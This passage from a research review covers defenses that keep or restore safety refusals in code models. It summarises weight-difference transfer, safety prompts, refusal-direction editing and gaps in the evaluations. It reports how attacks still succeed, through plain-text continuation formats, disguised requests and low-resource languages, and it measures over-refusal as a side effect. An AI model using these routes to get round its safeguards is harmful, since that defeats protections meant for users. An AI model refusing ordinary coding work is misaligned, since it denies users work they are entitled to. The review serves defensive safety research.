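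SafeHold seems to conflict with this study, because it trains on the same stock refusal for all eight requests but reports only 2.73% over-refusal. Over-refusal rises considerably at other weights, which suggests that the problem may remain. Replacing the single refusal with varied, specific explanations would be an easy experiment.

For coding models, the study matters most for requests such as killing a process or attacking a test server, where alarming words are normal. Its main experiments didn't include programming tasks, so it's unclear how much reason-only training would help with such requests.

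### Moving safety through the weights

The methods above need training. Another approach treats safety tuning as a change to the model's weights that developers can copy. If θ stands for all the weights, the difference between a chat model and its base is

δ = θ_chat − θ_base

Adding some of this difference to a model that has lost its refusals might restore them:

θ_restored = θ_fine-tuned + λδ

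Here λ controls how much to add. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced a version called RESTA, which uses a difference produced specifically by safety tuning. RESTA treats a fine-tuned model's weights as the sum of a useful change for the new task and an unwanted step away from safety. Adding the safety difference should cancel that step.

Suppose a base model has only two weights, 1.0 and 2.0, and safety tuning changes them to 1.5 and 2.0. The difference δ is (0.5, 0). Fine-tuning on code then moves the weights to 1.2 and 2.6, so the first weight has lost 0.3 of the 0.5 that safety tuning added. Adding 0.6δ gives 1.5 and 2.6, which restores the safety change and keeps what the model learned about code. In real models, both changes are spread over billions of weights and overlap, so the repair won't be this exact.

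*Safe LoRA* (2024) instead uses the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model to restrict the fine-tuning update. It projects each layer's LoRA update onto the directions in which the two models differ. It keeps the original update if the projection changes it little, and otherwise uses the projected version. By default, it uses the official chat and base models as the aligned and unaligned models, so users don't have to train either.

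Projection can behave quite differently from addition. In the two-weight example, projecting the coding update (−0.3, 0.6) onto the direction of δ leaves (−0.3, 0), which discards the coding improvement and keeps the damage to safety. This is an extreme case, because the real method works with large matrices and many directions. But it shows that projection limits an update to certain directions and does not ensure that the update moves towards safety rather than away from it.

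Published results for weight editing range from good to poor. In *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), an edit based on weight differences reduced the attack success rate on one set of general harmful requests from 42.42% to 24.85% in a Llama 2 model. The full method, which also adjusts the model's activations, reduced it to 11.82% and also lowered attack success rates in models fine-tuned for mathematics and code.

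SafeMERGE did much worse in Tian and colleagues' tests on malicious code. It cut average attack success only from 95.08% to 82.75% and left HumanEval scores below those of the undefended models. The test was unusually hard because all of the training data was harmful. They were also comparing SafeMERGE with their own method. Still, this is the most relevant result here for coding models, and it gives little reason to rely on copied weights after a deliberate attack.

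One likely problem is that δ, the difference between a chat model and its base, contains far more than safety, including instruction following, tone and whatever makes chat models worse at infilling. Adding all of δ to the base model produces the chat model. Adding half might give a compromise between refusal and infilling skill, but the two may not change at the same rate.

Later work tries to isolate the safety part. *LSSF* (2026) extracts a small set of directions from the difference and adds only those. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trains safety as a separate LoRA file from the start. The measured overlap between the safety update and the model's existing weights was usually below 0.1 with LoRA training and generally above 0.4 when all weights were trained. The researchers conclude that such a file can serve as a removable safety patch. Low overlap makes the patch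 less likely to damage other skills, but only a behavioral test can show whether infilling still works.

These methods also need a good safety-tuned model to copy from. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), Safe LoRA performed poorly with Mistral 7B Instruct as the aligned model, so the researchers used Zephyr 7B instead. *SafeMERGE* reports that an off-the-shelf Instruct model was also insufficient for Qwen 2. Many code models have an "Instruct" version with little safety tuning, so subtracting the base model from it gives a difference that contains little safety.

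Adding the difference to an unrelated base model should usually fail. The two models may have different numbers of weights, which makes the addition impossible. Even if the numbers match, each model developed its own internal representations during training, so the weights won't have the same roles and adding the difference would be close to adding noise.

A related base model is more promising. Code Llama started from Llama 2's weights, so someone could take the difference in weights between Llama 2 Chat and Llama 2 and add it to the Code Llama base model of the same size. Code Llama's extra 500 billion tokens of training may have moved its weights too far for this to work. There seems to be no published test of whether a code base model modified this way refuses malicious requests and can still fill in missing code.

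### Changing the prompt between training and use

The prompt format can also determine how much refusal survives. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) compared prompt templates, some of which included a safety prompt (an instruction to behave safely). Models lost much of their safety when the same template was used during and after fine-tuning. Leaving the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adding it when people used the model worked best.

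In some cases, including the recommended safety prompt in fine-tuning left the model less safe than never using one at all. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks provides thousands of examples in which the model complies after the safety prompt, so it may learn that the prompt requires nothing unusual.

Adding a safety prompt without further training barely raises refusal rates in many coding models. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on the nine chat models in their study, the average refusal rate rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Refusals rose from 14.3% to 28.5% in Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, barely changed in the DeepSeek-Coder models and fell from 22.8% to 18.3% in Llama 3.2 3B.

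Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of format more recently, though they didn't test the 2024 method. Before their further training, Llama 3 70B Instruct had an attack success rate of 3.0% or less on three attacks that kept the chat format, but 90.0% when the same kinds of requests were presented as plain text to continue. A model's refusals can therefore depend on chat markers that autocomplete doesn't use.

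The 2024 advice is hard to follow in autocomplete. A developer who fine-tunes a model for infilling normally uses the same markers in training and in the editor, and infilling formats have no standard place for a safety prompt. The developer could add a safety instruction as a comment in the editor's prompts and leave it out of the training data. That would be easy to try, but it could make the completions worse.

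### Strengthening refusal inside the model

Researchers can also strengthen refusal without training on new examples. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) calculated each model's refusal direction, then made a small permanent change to the weights that pushes activations in that direction.

This helped most in chat models that refused less to begin with. Yi 6B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 79.5% to 92.7%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests mostly changed little. The side effects were larger in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. Its refusal rate rose from 90.4% to 99.3%, but the share of ordinary instructions it followed fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. Those instructions were not chosen to look harmful, so the test probably understates over-refusal.

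The method also restored refusal in some models that others had fine-tuned to ignore safety. One based on Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 65.8% to 100% of harmful requests, while a smaller one went only from 23.5% to 46.0%. The researchers first had to give these models a safety prompt, because otherwise there was too little refusal to measure. Without it, three of the four models ended up less safe than before. The method seems to need some remaining refusal to amplify, which could limit its use on a base code model.

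After the change, Qwen2.5 7B refused every plain harmful request, but the attack success rate on a hard set of disguised requests was still 36.7%, down from 90.7%. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't report programming scores. Because the change is permanent, it would also affect the model when it fills a gap in a file, and might make it stop, refuse or corrupt the code.

The mechanism for refusing appears to transfer fairly well between human languages, but it is of little use if the model doesn't recognize a request as harmful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages but that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9%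 in Yoruba.

Yuan and colleagues trained only in English, yet attack success stayed between 1% and 3% in English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese, all of which have plenty of training text. Programming languages may be more like Yoruba, which has little, and this could help explain why models in RMCBench refused so rarely in some of them.

### What the tests leave out

The table shows which abilities the researchers measured. "General only" means that their harmful requests covered many subjects and they reported no separate result for malicious code.

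| Method | Malicious code | Coding ability | Over-refusal | Completion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeHold | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate result | No |
| MOCHA training | Yes | Yes | No | No separate result | No |
| Refusal at any position | General only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons without stock refusals | General only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stronger refusal direction | General only | No | Ordinary requests only | No | No |

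Tian and colleagues' comparison tested SafeMERGE, a weight-transfer method, on malicious code, coding ability and over-refusal, but SafeMERGE has no results on infilling. SafeHold has the broadest evidence for malicious code in chat, and training a model to refuse at any position has the best evidence for completion. These last two methods could work together, since SafeHold protects refusal during later training and the other teaches a model to refuse after harmful text has begun.

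These methods would be easiest to test on search-and-replace infilling, because it leaves room for an ordinary refusal. Testing them on infilling with markers would be harder, but a version of Yuan and colleagues' method could train the model to produce a special stop signal, instead of "sorry", at each position in a malicious completion.

A good first experiment would be to apply each defense to Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct, which can already use infilling markers, and give it the same malicious and harmless files in both formats. Researchers would need to count refusals, empty suggestions and broken code separately.
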